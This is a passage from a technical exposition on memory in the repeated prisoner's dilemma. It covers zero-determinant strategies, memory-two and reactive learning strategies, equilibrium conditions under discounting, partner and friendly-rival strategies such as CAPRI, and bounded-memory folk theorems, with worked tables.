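|---|---|---|---|
| CC | either | 5/11 | C |
| CD | D | 1/11 | C |
| DC | C | 2/11 | C |
| DC | D | 1/11 | D |
| DD | D | 2/11 | D |

The older round makes a difference only after DC. Y then cooperates in two cases out of three, so the equivalent memory-one strategy cooperates with probability 2/3. In Y's own order of outcomes, that strategy is (1, 2/3, 1, 0). Either strategy earns Y an average of 2 and X an average of 32/11, about 2.91.

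The two strategies produce different sequences of moves. Tit-for-two-tats never punishes an isolated defection, while its substitute punishes one a third of the time. X cannot notice this because she remembers only one round. Press and Dyson write that, to her, Y's longer history is "merely a peculiar kind of random number generator".

The substitute depends on how X plays. If she cooperates with probability p₃ after DC, the 2/3 becomes 1/(2 − p₃). Press and Dyson point out that Y would have to play or simulate the game for a while to find his short-memory equivalent.

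Given the theorem, we can find out how a memory-one strategy fares against all possible opponents by checking only memory-one opponents. Stewart, Parsons and Plotkin (2016) rely on this in *Evolutionary consequences of behavioral diversity* when they restrict their analysis to memory-one strategies.

### Changing strategy quickly

Press and Dyson also prove that Y gains nothing by changing his strategy on every move to keep play from settling into the long-run shares that the determinant method uses. Each row of the transition matrix contains only one of Y's four probabilities, and its entries are linear in that probability. Averaging several such matrices therefore gives the same matrix as using the average of each probability.

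Suppose that CC occurs 400 times in a long game, and that Y cooperates next with probability 0.9 on 100 of those occasions and 0.5 on the other 300. The expected number of moves from CC to each of the other outcomes is then the same as if Y had always cooperated with probability 0.6. The same averaging works for the other three outcomes. So even if Y constantly changes his strategy, the shares of the four outcomes match the long-run shares under one fixed strategy. Since X's relation holds against every fixed strategy, it also holds against Y's changing one.

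This proof assumes that X keeps her strategy constant. If she switches between equalizers in response to Y's play, she first has to observe him long enough to learn how he plays, and he may be adjusting at the same time. Press and Dyson advise her to change slowly and to avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so that the averages settle quickly.

### Several opponents, and copies of oneself

Press and Dyson's heading for their theorem, "Shortest-Memory Player Sets the Rules of the Game", is broader than their proof, which concerns average payoffs in one pairing. The memory-one substitute for tit-for-two-tats cooperates after DC with probability 2/3 against an X with p₃ = 1/2, but with probability 4/5 against an X with p₃ = 3/4. So a Y who plays tit-for-two-tats against both has no single memory-one equivalent.

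Glynatsi and Knight (2019), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, tested whether longer memory raises payoffs. In each of 152 trials, they drew two memory-one opponents at random and searched for the single strategy that earned the most on average against the pair. They searched once among memory-one strategies and once among Gambler strategies, which also take account of the opponent's first two moves and have 17 probabilities to set. The best Gambler never did worse than the best memory-one strategy, and it often did better.

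The Gambler never did worse, as expected, because it can ignore the first two moves and play like a memory-one strategy. Its advantage probably comes from using those moves to help identify its opponent. Both searches were numerical and could have missed the best strategy, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The theorem still holds for each opponent taken separately.

A different objection comes from Adami and Hintze (2013), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*. They accept the theorem for a single pairing but note that in a population a strategy also meets copies of itself. An equalizer that holds every opponent to 2 also holds its copies to 2, when they could earn 3 by cooperating. Adami and Hintze calculate the payoffs of an equalizer that recognises its own kind by a tag, such as a visible mark, and cooperates with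 it. Each cell gives the payoff of the strategy in the row:

| | against the tagged equalizer | against always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged equalizer | 3 | 0.75 |
| Always-defect | 2 | 1 |

Without the tag, the payoff of 3 would be 2, and a defector would earn at least as much as the equalizer against either opponent. The tag lets the equalizer do better than a defector once equalizers are common enough, although defectors can win back much of this advantage by learning to recognise one another.

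Adami and Hintze argue that a long memory could replace the tag. A player could make an unusual sequence of moves and check for replies that a memory-one player would be unlikely to give. They do not construct such a strategy, and they expect that impostors would evolve to imitate it. Stewart and colleagues also mention kin recognition as a way memory can matter. None of this contradicts the theorem, because when two players have equally long memories, there is no older history that only one of them knows, and so nothing to average out.

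### Relations across two rounds

X may also benefit from a longer memory. In *Memory-two zero-determinant strategies in repeated games*, Ueda (2021) constructs strategies that enforce relations between the payoffs of consecutive rounds.

The method extends the argument that adds up the changes in X's probability of cooperating, which average zero whatever Y does. A memory-one zero-determinant strategy makes these changes equal to a combination of the last round's payoffs. With two rounds of memory, X can also use products of a payoff from the last round and one from the round before. The long-run average of such a product is a correlation, so X can enforce a linear relation between correlations and average payoffs.

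Let u_X(t) and u_Y(t) be the payoffs in round t. Ueda's first example enforces

average of (u_Y(t+1) − P)(u_X(t) − S) = 0.

With the standard payoffs, X's probabilities of cooperating are:

| Last round | Before it: CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| CD | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| DC | 0.15 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Since P = 1 and S = 0, the relation means that the average of u_Y(t+1)u_X(t) equals X's average payoff. In other words, if each of Y's payoffs counts in proportion to what X earned one round earlier, his weighted average is always 1. It does not place the two players' ordinary averages on a line:

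| Y's strategy | X's average | Y's average | Average of u_Y(t+1)u_X(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 4.25 | 1.13 | 4.25 |
| Tosses a coin | 2.84 | 0.88 | 2.84 |
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Three of Ueda's other strategies are variants of tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat repeats X's last action after CC or DD and switches it after CD or DC. In the variants, X switches with a probability that depends on the round before:

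| Strategy | CC before | CD before | DC before | DD before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Extended tit-for-tat | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Type-2 extended tit-for-tat | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Fickle tit-for-tat, standard payoffs | 1 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 1/3 |

Tit-for-tat sets X's average lead over Y to zero. The variants do the same for a weighted average, using the numbers in the table as weights. Fickle tit-for-tat, for instance, gives more weight to rounds that follow high joint earnings.

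Ueda describes the relation that extended tit-for-tat enforces as a kind of fairness condition, but it allows very unequal payoffs. Rounds that follow DC have no weight in the relation, so X can exploit an unconditional cooperator forever, earning 5 to his 0, without breaking it. She will do so once she has defected twice in a row, which has a one-half chance of happening after a single accidental defection. The type-2 version has the opposite weakness, and Ueda notes that a player who always defects can exploit it.

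Ueda checked the relations in simulations of 100,000 rounds and extended the method to any number of remembered rounds. All of this work assumes no discounting. Some relations, such as the first one with the two players' payoffs exchanged, would again require probabilities below 0 or above 1. The players care about their average payoffs, so a correlation matters to them only in how it limits the possible averages.

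### The next-round correction

In November 2025, Dimou and McAvoy settled the remaining question of whether X can use a longer memory to enforce new relations between the averages themselves, for games with and without discounting.

They start from a gap g(x, y), which measures how far the outcome of one round is from the relation that X wants. For the family of lines in the previous section it is

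g = κ − u_X − χ(κ − u_Y).

X enforces the relation if the expected discounted sum of the gaps is zero whatever Y does. Dimou and McAvoy build on an earlier result of McAvoy and Christoph Hauert, which gives a sufficient condition for this. A memory-one strategy enforces the relation if there is a number ψ(x) for each of X's actions such that, after every outcome,

g(x, y) = ψ(x) − δE[ψ(x′)] − (1 − δ)E[ψ(x⁰)].

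Here x′ is X's next action, x⁰ is her opening action and E is the expected value. If we multiply the equation for round t, counting from zero, by δᵗ and add up all the rounds, the second term in each round cancels the first term in the next, leaving only the value of ψ for the opening action. The last terms add up to the expected value of the same quantity, because (1 − δ)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1, so the expected total is zero. Without discounting, the last term disappears and the condition becomes the one from the previous section.

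The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It does not cover the players in the previous section who fix a payoff by choosing with constant probabilities, because their two possible gaps cancel only in expectation. To cover such cases, Dimou and McAvoy let X remember her mixed action, meaning her probability of cooperating, instead of the action that resulted. If she cooperated with probability 0.7 and the random draw produced a defection, she remembers 0.7. A strategy that uses only this number and Y's last action is called a reactive learning strategy. For these strategies, the corresponding condition on mixed actions is necessary and sufficient.

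### Why unlimited memory adds nothing

Dimou and McAvoy prove that if a strategy with any amount of memory can enforce a given relation, then a reactive learning strategy built from only two mixed actions can enforce the same relation at the same discount factor.

With one of them, the high action, the expected gap is never below zero, whatever Y does. With the low action it is never above zero. In each round X plays the high action with some probability and the low action otherwise, and she adjusts this probability after seeing Y's move. Let H_min and H_max be the smallest and largest gaps that Y can cause when she plays the high action, and L_min and L_max the same for the low action. The construction works if

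H_max − H_min ≤ δ(H_max − L_max) and L_max − L_min ≤ δ(H_min − L_min).

The left-hand sides measure how much Y can vary the gap within a round, and the right-hand sides limit how much variation X can correct later.

The proof that two such actions always exist begins by removing X's memory of her own moves. Averaging over her earlier random choices gives X a replacement strategy that depends only on Y's past moves. In matching pennies, for example, suppose X tosses a coin once and repeats the result forever. She averages zero against any sequence Y has fixed in advance, but Y can win every later round if he watches the first. Under the replacement strategy, she tosses the coin again in every round and averages zero whatever Y does.

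Now let h be any history of Y's moves, and let D(h) be the discounted total that the gaps from now on must reach for the whole game to come out at zero. If Y plays y next, then

g = D(h) − δD(h, y).

D is zero at the start, and it stays bounded because the gaps are bounded. Let A be its largest value and B its smallest, so A ≥ 0 ≥ B. Where D equals A, the gap in the next round is at least (1 − δ)A and at most A − δB. Where D equals B, the gap is at most (1 − δ)B and at least B − δA. Substituting these bounds shows that the mixed actions X uses at the two extremes satisfy both inequalities. (If D only approaches its extremes, the same argument works in the limit.)

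X never needs more than two mixed actions and one remembered probability. But that probability can depend on every move Y has made, so it can carry a great deal of information. Dimou and McAvoy describe reactive learning strategies as compressing a long history of simple information into a short memory of richer information. Their theorem therefore does not imply that remembering the last pair of actions is always enough.

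The theorem applies to any function of a single round's outcome, including functions that do not describe a line. For example, X can count negative gaps 1.2 times as heavily as positive ones and make the weighted gap average zero. The unweighted gap then averages zero or more, so the payoffs are confined to one side of a line rather than to the line itself. The theorem does not cover Ueda's correlations because they involve two rounds at once.

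### When an ordinary memory-one strategy is enough

If the high and low actions are C and D, X does not need to remember her probability. Her next probability is a weighted average of what she would do after C and after D, so she gets the same expected result by reacting to the action she actually took. Dimou and McAvoy prove that in two-by-two games C and D are the best choice of high and low actions if the same action by Y gives the larger gap whichever action X takes. With the standard payoffs, this covers every line with χ ≥ 1, including extortion, generosity and equalizers. The guarantee fails only for some downward-sloping lines, with χ between −4 and −1.5.

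In some games the gap is also the sum of a term that depends only on X's action and a term that depends only on Y's. This is true of every linear payoff relation in the donation game. X can then use a reactive strategy, which depends only on Y's last action.

One of their examples shows how remembering a probability can help. If X goes up, Y gets 4 by going left or 1 by going right. If she goes down, he gets −1 by going left or 0 by going right. X wants to hold Y's average payoff at 0. If her building blocks are up and down, she needs a δ of at least 3/4. Suppose she replaces up with a coin toss between up and down. The toss gives Y an expected payoff of 1.5 if he goes left or 0.5 if he goes right, and a δ of 2/3 is enough.

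Under the resulting strategy at δ = 2/3, X begins by going down and switches between going down and tossing the coin whenever Y goes left. If Y always goes left, his expected payoffs alternate between −1 and 1.5, and each 1.5 is worth 1 when discounted by one round. A player who remembered only her last action could not follow this rule, because after going down she would not know whether she had done so deliberately or because of the coin toss.

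### How patient the players must be

For the lines with χ ≥ 1 at the standard payoffs, the two inequalities give the minimum discount factor directly. Take extortion with χ = 3 and κ = 1. The gap is 4 after CC, 13 after CD, −7 after DC and 0 after DD. The high action is to cooperate, with a variation of 13 − 4 = 9, and the first inequality requires 9 ≤ 13δ. For the low action, defecting, the second inequality requires 7 ≤ 11δ. The first requirement is the stricter one, so δ must be at least 9/13, or about 0.69. The same calculation for any χ ≥ 1 gives

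δ_min = 1 − 2(χ − 1)/(4χ + 1).

| χ | Minimum δ | Average number of rounds at that δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | infinite |
| 2 | 7/9 ≈ 0.78 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 9/13 ≈ 0.69 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 13/21 ≈ 0.62 | 2.63 |
| 10 | 23/41 ≈ 0.56 | 2.28 |
| equalizer (χ → ∞) | 1/2 | 2 |

These minimums apply to all strategies, however long their memory. Dimou and McAvoy prove that whatever X can enforce at one discount factor, she can enforce at any higher one. A relation close to equality thus requires a longer game than severe extortion. As χ rises, X's cooperation and defection move the payoffs further to opposite sides of the line, relative to the variation Y can cause, and X can make up for a deviation sooner.

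κ does not appear in the formula, so an extortioner and a generous player with the same χ need the same patience. They have to open differently, though. With discounting, the first round permanently affects the total, so an extortioner must begin by defecting and a generous player must begin by cooperating.

For χ = 3 at the minimum δ of 9/13, the extortionate strategy opens with D and then plays (1, 0, 7/9, 0). If Y always cooperates, X gets 41/11 and Y gets 21/11, the same payoffs as without discounting. An equalizer can fix Y's expected payoff at 2 even when δ = 1/2 and the game lasts only two rounds on average. X opens with C or D with equal probability and then plays (1, 0, 1/2, 0). If Y always defects, he gets 5 or 1 in the first round, an average of 3, and 1 in every later round, so his expected payoff is (1/2)(3) + (1/2)(1) = 2.

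### Why tit-for-tat needs an endless game

At χ = 1 the minimum discount factor reaches 1. The reason is easiest to see with tit-for-tat. With the standard payoffs, a player who defects on a cooperator gains a lead of 5, and the lead does not change when both take the same action. Tit-for-tat answers a defection one round later, when winning back the 5 is worth only 5δ. If X cooperates on the opening move with probability p₀ and then copies Y, the difference between their payoffs is

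s_Y − s_X = 5(1 − δ)(p₀ − c),

where c is the discounted share of rounds in which Y cooperates. X cannot choose p₀ to match every possible c. At δ = 0.9, if she opens with C and Y always defects, he gets 1.4 and she gets 0.9. If she opens with D and he always cooperates, she gets 3.2 and he gets 2.7. As δ approaches 1, the difference disappears for any c.

Dimou and McAvoy prove that in a symmetric game, whatever strategy X uses, she can enforce equal payoffs under discounting only if she could also do so while ignoring the past. Let the gap be Y's payoff minus X's. If X had a low action that always put her strictly ahead, Y would have one too, because the game is symmetric, and they cannot both be ahead. So L_max is 0. By the same reasoning, X has no high action that always puts Y strictly ahead, so H_min is also 0. The first inequality then becomes H_max ≤ δH_max, which requires either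 δ = 1 or H_max = 0. If H_max is 0, X can keep the payoffs equal by playing the high action every round.

In asymmetric games, X can sometimes enforce equal payoffs with discounting. Dimou and McAvoy consider a donation game in which X pays 1 to give Y 3, while Y pays 1 to give X only 2. If X cooperates, Y comes out ahead by 1 when he cooperates and by 4 when he defects. If X defects, Y falls behind by 3 when he cooperates and is level with her when he defects. Both inequalities then give a minimum δ of 3/4. At δ = 3/4, the strategy that enforces equal payoffs is tit-for-tat with an opening defection.

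## Proofs of how memory changes the set of equilibria

Longer memory adds little to what X can enforce, but it affects which pairs of strategies are stable. Whether a pair is a Nash equilibrium depends on how each strategy treats a player who deviates. A memory-one player who remembers only that both players defected last round cannot tell whether that was the first round of a punishment or the tenth. So she can punish a persistent defector for one round, forever, or for a random length of time, but not for exactly two rounds.

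### Testing a pair of strategies

To prove that a pair of strategies is an equilibrium, one must show that neither player can gain by switching to any other strategy, including those with unlimited memory. Checking a finite number of strategies is enough. If X has memory n, her next move depends only on the last n outcomes, so Y faces the same prospects whenever the same n outcomes come up. An action that is best for him after those outcomes once is best after them every time. He therefore has a best response that assigns a fixed action to each n-round history, which is a deterministic memory-n strategy. LaPorte and colleagues credit this result to Levínský, Neyman and Zelený.

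When players remember one round and discount future payoffs, there are 32 deviations to check for each player. Without discounting, checking 11 of them is enough, and no shorter list is sufficient. With two rounds of memory, the full list has about 2.1 million deviations.

### Equilibria with one round of memory

LaPorte and colleagues find the main memory-one equilibria with a shortcut, testing each pair of strategies against only four opponents who can see the current move. They look at pairs in which both players use the same p₁ to p₄ but may open differently, and in which play follows a repeating pattern from the first round without randomising. The pattern can be constant cooperation, constant defection, alternation between CD and DC, alternation between CC and DD, or CD in every round.

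Players who open with C and have p₁ = 1 cooperate throughout. This is an equilibrium exactly when

(1 − p₂)(R − P) − p₄(T − R) ≥ (T − R)(1 − δ)/δ and

(1 − p₂)(R − S) − p₃(T − R) ≥ (T − R)(1 − δ)/δ.

The first inequality makes always-defect unprofitable. The second does the same for a strategy that defects on the opening move and after CC, and cooperates after anything else. At the standard payoffs they become

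p₂ + p₄ ≤ 2 − 1/δ and 3p₂ + 2p₃ ≤ 5 − 2/δ.

| Strategy | To deter always-defect | To deter defection only at the start and after CC | Cooperation is an equilibrium if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | δ ≥ 1/2 | δ ≥ 2/5 | δ ≥ 1/2 |
| Tit-for-tat | δ ≥ 1/2 | δ ≥ 2/3 | δ ≥ 2/3 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, x = 1/4 | δ ≥ 2/3 | δ ≥ 8/9 | δ ≥ 8/9 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | δ = 1 | δ ≥ 2/5 | never for δ < 1 |

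Sustaining cooperation takes more patience with tit-for-tat than with grim trigger, because a defector can restore cooperation. A player who defects only in the first round and after mutual cooperation earns a repeating cycle of 5, 0 and 3 against tit-for-tat, which is better than a steady 3 if δ is below 2/3. Win-stay lose-shift returns to cooperation after a single round of mutual defection, even if the other player keeps defecting, so a persistent defector earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. These payoffs average 3, but the 5 comes first, so any discounting makes defection the better choice.

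The table below gives the conditions for all the classes at the standard payoffs.

| Pattern of play | Conditions | Some strategy meets them if |
|---|---|---|
| CC every round | p₂ + p₄ ≤ 2 − 1/δ; 3p₂ + 2p₃ ≤ 5 − 2/δ | δ ≥ 1/2 |
| DD every round | p₁ + 2p₃ ≤ 1/δ; p₂ + 4p₃ ≤ 1/δ | always |
| CD and DC in turn | 5p₁ ≤ 2(1 + δ)/δ; 5(1 − p₄) ≥ (1 + δ)/δ | δ ≥ 1/4 |
| CC and DD in turn | impossible to satisfy | never |
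| CD every round | impossible to satisfy | never |
| Two equalizers | 2/(1 − δ(p₁ − p₄)) = 3/(1 − δ(p₁ − p₃)) = 4/(1 − δ(p₂ − p₄)) | δ ≥ 1/2 |

Tit-for-tat appears in three of these classes, depending on the opening moves. If both players open with C, they cooperate forever, which is an equilibrium when δ is at least 2/3. If only one opens with C, they take turns exploiting each other, which is an equilibrium when δ is between 1/4 and 2/3. Above 2/3, the player due to exploit would rather start mutual cooperation, and below 1/4, the player due to be exploited would rather defect. If both open with D, they defect forever, which is an equilibrium only when δ is at most 1/4.

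Alternating between CC and DD fails in the prisoner's dilemma because a player who defects in a CC round gains 2, and the other player can't punish this by defecting in the next round, when both were going to defect anyway. In the stag hunt, the same pattern is an equilibrium at every δ, since CC (both hunt stag) and DD (both hunt hare) are each equilibria of a single round. Permanent CD fails in the prisoner's dilemma because the cooperator gets 0 and can get at least 1 by defecting. It can be stable in the snowdrift game, with the same driver shovelling every time.

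Cooperation is harder to sustain in the snowdrift game. Grim trigger requires δ ≥ 0.8, because a driver facing permanent defection can still shovel alone and get 2.5. Tit-for-tat cannot sustain cooperation at any δ, because a player who alternates against it earns 5 and 2.5 in turn, which is better than earning 3 every round from mutual cooperation.

Two equalizers are in equilibrium because neither player can change their own payoff, so neither gains by switching strategies or by staying. LaPorte and colleagues leave out other equilibria in which the players randomise, because these also rely on exact indifference and a small change in the payoffs or in δ could destroy them. Their list adds alternation between CC and DD to Stewart and Plotkin's 2014 classification, but it does not cover strategy pairs that settle into a pattern only after some initial rounds.

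### Punishing for exactly two rounds

Adding a second round of memory repairs win-stay lose-shift. Under the new rule, each player cooperates if the two players' actions matched in each of the last two rounds, and defects otherwise. Both cooperate in the first round, and in the second they look only at the first. This is one of the all-or-none strategies, which Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017) studied in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*. According to *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, the version with memory k follows from three requirements: mutual cooperation, error correction, and retaliation over k rounds.

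If Y defects once and then follows the rule again, play continues like this:

| | Y defects | Next round | Next round | From then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome (X, Y) | CD | DD | DD | CC |
| Y's payoff | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Change from constant cooperation | +2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Defecting does not pay if 2 ≤ 2δ + 2δ², or

δ + δ² ≥ 1,

which holds when δ is at least (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.62. Y could also defect in every round, earning 5, 1, 1, 5, 1, 1 and so on, but the condition for that is the same. If he cooperates during the punishment, he gets 0 instead of 1 and restarts the count, because the players' actions no longer match. No other deviation does better.

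Punishing defection for k rounds sustains cooperation only if δ + δ² + … + δᵏ ≥ 1. The minimum δ falls to about 0.54 for three rounds and approaches grim trigger's 1/2 as k grows, so each extra round of memory makes cooperation stable for slightly less patient players. In the donation game without discounting, the condition is b/c ≥ (k + 1)/k, so a second round of punishment lowers the required benefit from 2c to 1.5c.

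A memory-one player can also lengthen the punishment by making its length random. She plays win-stay lose-shift, except that after DD she cooperates only with probability p₄. The condition p₂ + p₄ ≤ 2 − 1/δ allows p₄ = 1/2 when δ = 2/3. After an accidental defection, however, the two players randomize independently, and mutual cooperation returns only when both happen to cooperate in the same round. This takes six rounds on average from the first round of mutual defection. Two players using the two-round rule need exactly two, because they count the same rounds.

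The two-round rule has another advantage over tit-for-tat, whose threat to punish is not always credible. Suppose that both play tit-for-tat and Y defects by accident. Tit-for-tat then requires X to defect, which starts an alternation worth 5/(1 + δ) per round to her. If she forgives him instead, she gets 3 per round. She therefore prefers to forgive when δ is above 2/3, even though the equilibrium depends on the threat of punishment. A pair of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if neither player would want to depart from it after any history, including histories that the strategies would never produce. The two-round rule meets this stricter condition whenever δ + δ² ≥ 1. Its punishment is mutual defection, and a player who tries to end it early only prolongs it.

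### Partner strategies

Glynatsi and colleagues call a strategy a partner if it is never the first to defect and forms a Nash equilibrium with itself. They look for partners among the reactive-n strategies, mainly in the donation game without discounting.

Restricting X to reactive strategies shortens the list of deviations further. Her behaviour depends only on Y's last n actions, so Y has a best response that also depends only on his own last n actions. There are 16 deterministic strategies of this kind for n = 2 and 256 for n = 3. Each produces a sequence of moves that eventually repeats, whatever X does. For n = 2, the only sequences that matter in the donation game are constant defection and alternation between D and C.

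Let p with the index CD be X's probability of cooperating when Y cooperated two rounds ago and defected in the last round. The conditions for a partner are then:

| Memory | Conditions | With b = 2c |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive-1 | p_C = 1; p_D ≤ 1 − c/b | p_D ≤ 1/2 |
| Reactive-2 | p_CC = 1; (p_CD + p_DC)/2 ≤ 1 − c/(2b); p_DD ≤ 1 − c/b | average of p_CD and p_DC ≤ 3/4; p_DD ≤ 1/2 |

The condition on the average follows from how a single defection changes Y's payoff. Y saves c by defecting once, but X remembers the defection for two rounds, first as CD and then as DC. Y's expected loss is (1 − p_CD)b in the next round and (1 − p_DC)b in the one after. If these losses add up to at least c, Y gains nothing by defecting.

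X can therefore choose when to punish. With b = 2c, the strategies (1, 1/2, 1, 1/2), (1, 1, 1/2, 1/2) and (1, 3/4, 3/4, 1/2), listed in the order CC, CD, DC, DD, are all partners. The first is generous tit-for-tat, which reacts at once. The second reacts a round late, and the third spreads its reaction over both rounds. Tit-for-two-tats, (1, 1, 1, 0), is not a partner. It never retaliates if Y defects every other round, so with b = 2 and c = 1, Y averages 1.5 instead of the 1 he would get by always cooperating.

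For longer memories, Glynatsi and colleagues obtain a simple rule if X counts only Y's defections and ignores their timing. If Y has defected k times in the last n rounds, X can cooperate with probability at most 1 − (k/n)(c/b). For n = 3 and b = 2c, the limits after zero, one, two and three defections are 1, 5/6, 2/3 and 1/2. X must cooperate with certainty if Y has not defected in those rounds. These strategies are equilibria even against opponents who remember more than n rounds.

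Glynatsi and colleagues also compare the volume of the set of partners with that of the reactive strategies that stabilise mutual defection. When cooperating reduces a player's own payoff by a small enough amount, partners take up the larger volume, and their relative share grows with the memory length n. A player who picks a strategy at random is therefore more likely to land near a partner when memory is longer. Nearly all partners remain approximate equilibria when errors are very rare. For larger error rates, they find variants of generous tit-for-tat that still sustain cooperation, but they leave open whether there are others.

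### All the reactive equilibria of an additive game

In *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026) find every symmetric equilibrium among reactive-1 strategies, not only the cooperative ones. Their games are additive, meaning that each payoff is the sum of one part that depends on X's action and another that depends on Y's, as in the donation game.

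Suppose X plays (p_C, p_D) and Y cooperates in a share y of the rounds. In the donation game, Y's average payoff is

y(b·p_C − c) + (1 − y)b·p_D,

regardless of the order of his moves. It is a weighted average of what he would get by always cooperating and by always defecting. If Y also plays (p_C, p_D) and ends up using both actions, the two parts must be equal, since otherwise he would do better by always choosing the more profitable action. If he uses only one action, it must pay at least as much as the other. This leaves three classes:

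| Actions used in equilibrium | Conditions | With b = 2c |
|---|---|---|
| only C | p_C = 1 and p_D ≤ 1 − c/b | p_D ≤ 1/2 |
| only D | p_D = 0 and p_C ≤ c/b | p_C ≤ 1/2 |
| both | p_C − p_D = c/b | p_C = p_D + 1/2 |

The strategies in the top row are the partners, including tit-for-tat if it opens with C, and those in the bottom row are equalizers. On a square with p_C and p_D as its axes, the three classes are line segments joined end to end. No other reactive strategy is in equilibrium with itself. The theorem covers games with any finite number of actions, with at most one class for each non-empty set of actions.

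The standard prisoner's dilemma is not additive, and there the order of moves does affect the payoffs. Against generous tit-for-tat with x = 0.4, Y averages 3 by always cooperating, 2.6 by always defecting, and 3.1 by alternating between defecting and cooperating, which gives him 5 in one round and an expected 1.2 in the next. Testing only the first two strategies would therefore wrongly suggest that cooperation is stable. Under the conditions of LaPorte and colleagues, the highest stable value of x is 1/3 in the limit of no discounting.

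### Friendly rivals

A partner ensures that Y cannot gain by exploiting her, but she may lose heavily if he tries. A rival never lets Y earn more than she does. Tit-for-tat is both a partner and a rival as long as nobody makes mistakes, but with rare errors, two tit-for-tat players no longer sustain cooperation.

Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, searched for deterministic strategies that are what they call friendly rivals despite rare errors. In the game without discounting, two players who both use such a strategy must cooperate almost all the time as the error rate goes to zero, and a player who uses it must never get a lower average payoff than his opponent, however much the opponent remembers.

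Together these requirements guarantee an equilibrium. Since 2R > T + S, the two players' average payoffs cannot add up to more than 2R. If X's average is at least as high as Y's, then Y's is at most R, which he already gets by playing the same strategy as X.

No deterministic memory-one strategy is both a rival and fully cooperative with itself when errors are rare. According to *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, only three of the 16 strategies cooperate with themselves in this way: always-cooperate, win-stay lose-shift and (1, 1, 1, 0). The rivals are tit-for-tat, (0, 0, 1, 0), grim trigger and always-defect.

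| Rounds remembered | Deterministic strategies | Friendly rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | 65,536 | 8 |
| 3 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 7.0 × 10¹² |

Only eight memory-two strategies, or one in 8,192, are friendly rivals. A third round of memory raises the number to seven trillion, although their share falls to about one in 2.6 million. Murase and Baek found them by using a supercomputer to check every memory-three strategy against the two requirements. About 4.3 trillion also meet a third requirement, that the strategy earn strictly more than always-cooperate when errors are rare. Without this advantage, unconditional cooperators could spread through a population and leave it open to defectors.

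What three rounds make possible is a quicker return to cooperation. The best-known memory-two friendly rival, TFT-ATFT, usually plays tit-for-tat but does the opposite after defecting by mistake. Murase and Baek's own example, CAPRI, has memory three. Suppose Y defects by mistake when both players use the same strategy:

| Strategy | Y's mistake | Next round | Next round | Next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
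| TFT-ATFT (X, Y) | CD | DD | DC | CC |
| CAPRI (X, Y) | CD | DC | CC | CC |

Under CAPRI, Y accepts one round of punishment, which gives X back the 5 she lost. No friendly rival can recover faster, because X has to defect at least once to avoid falling behind.

With only two rounds of memory, Y could exploit this shorter path. After CD and DC, both players have to cooperate, X because she has just punished and Y because he has just accepted punishment. If Y defects again instead, X remembers only DC followed by CD. This looks to her exactly as if she had made the mistake and Y had punished her, so she cooperates and his second defection goes unpunished. Y can repeat the cycle CD, DC, CD, CC, which at the standard payoffs gives him an average of 3.25 and X only 2. With a third round of memory, X can see that Y defected first, and she retaliates.

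CAPRI takes its name from its rules: cooperate after mutual cooperation, accept punishment for one's own mistake, punish the other player's defection once, recover cooperation when someone cooperates after mutual defection, and in all other cases defect. The study of the n-person public-goods game extends these rules to groups, using 2n − 1 rounds of memory, or three for a pair.

The guarantee of never falling behind fails under discounting. Two copies of a deterministic friendly rival must cooperate at some point, and until then they see only mutual defection. If X plays this strategy against a Y who always defects, she sees the same history and cooperates in the same round. She falls behind by 5 and never recovers it. This gap does not affect long-run average payoffs, but with δ below 1 it makes X's discounted payoff slightly lower than Y's.

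### Folk theorems with limited memory

All these results start from particular kinds of strategy. Economists have instead asked how much of the folk theorem's huge range of equilibria disappears if players can remember only the last M rounds. Robert Aumann suggested in 1981 that limiting memory might reduce this range. Sabourian (1998), in *Repeated games with M-period bounded memory (pure strategies)*, characterised the subgame-perfect outcomes for players who do not discount or randomise, and concluded that the set of equilibria "expands very fast".

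*The Bounded Memory Folk Theorem* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2011) proves that finite memory is enough for patient players who discount future payoffs. In a two-player game, a finite-memory subgame-perfect equilibrium in which nobody randomises can approximate any feasible pair of payoffs at or above both players' minimax levels, provided that some feasible pair lies strictly above both levels. The minimax levels here are those that the other player can impose with a fixed action. The required memory M depends on how close the approximation has to be, but the same M works for every target pair and every sufficiently high δ.

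Permanent punishment can fail when memory is finite, because old offences drop out of memory. Suppose that two players alternate between CD and DC, and punish any departure with permanent mutual defection. With unlimited memory, this is an equilibrium if they are patient enough. Now let them remember only M rounds, and consider a history in which only the oldest remembered round breaks the pattern. Under these strategies, both should defect. But the player whose turn it would have been to cooperate can cooperate instead. The other defects, so the new round fits the pattern, the old offence drops out of memory, and the alternation resumes. At the standard payoffs, this gives the player who cooperated 5δ/(1 + δ), which is more than the 1 from mutual defection when δ exceeds 1/4.

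Increasing M does not help, because there is always an oldest round. Agreeing to overlook an offence in that round does not help either, because the same problem would then arise for an offence one round more recent, and so on until the players overlooked every offence.

Barlo and colleagues solve the problem by building a signal into the pattern of play. In the prisoner's dilemma, each cycle starts with at least two rounds of CC, followed by at least one round of DD and then the other outcomes as often as the target payoffs require. Players who have just seen the complete run of CC know where they are in the cycle and can ignore everything before that run. If they see neither the signal nor a correct continuation, they defect until mutual defection fills their memory, and then start the cycle again.

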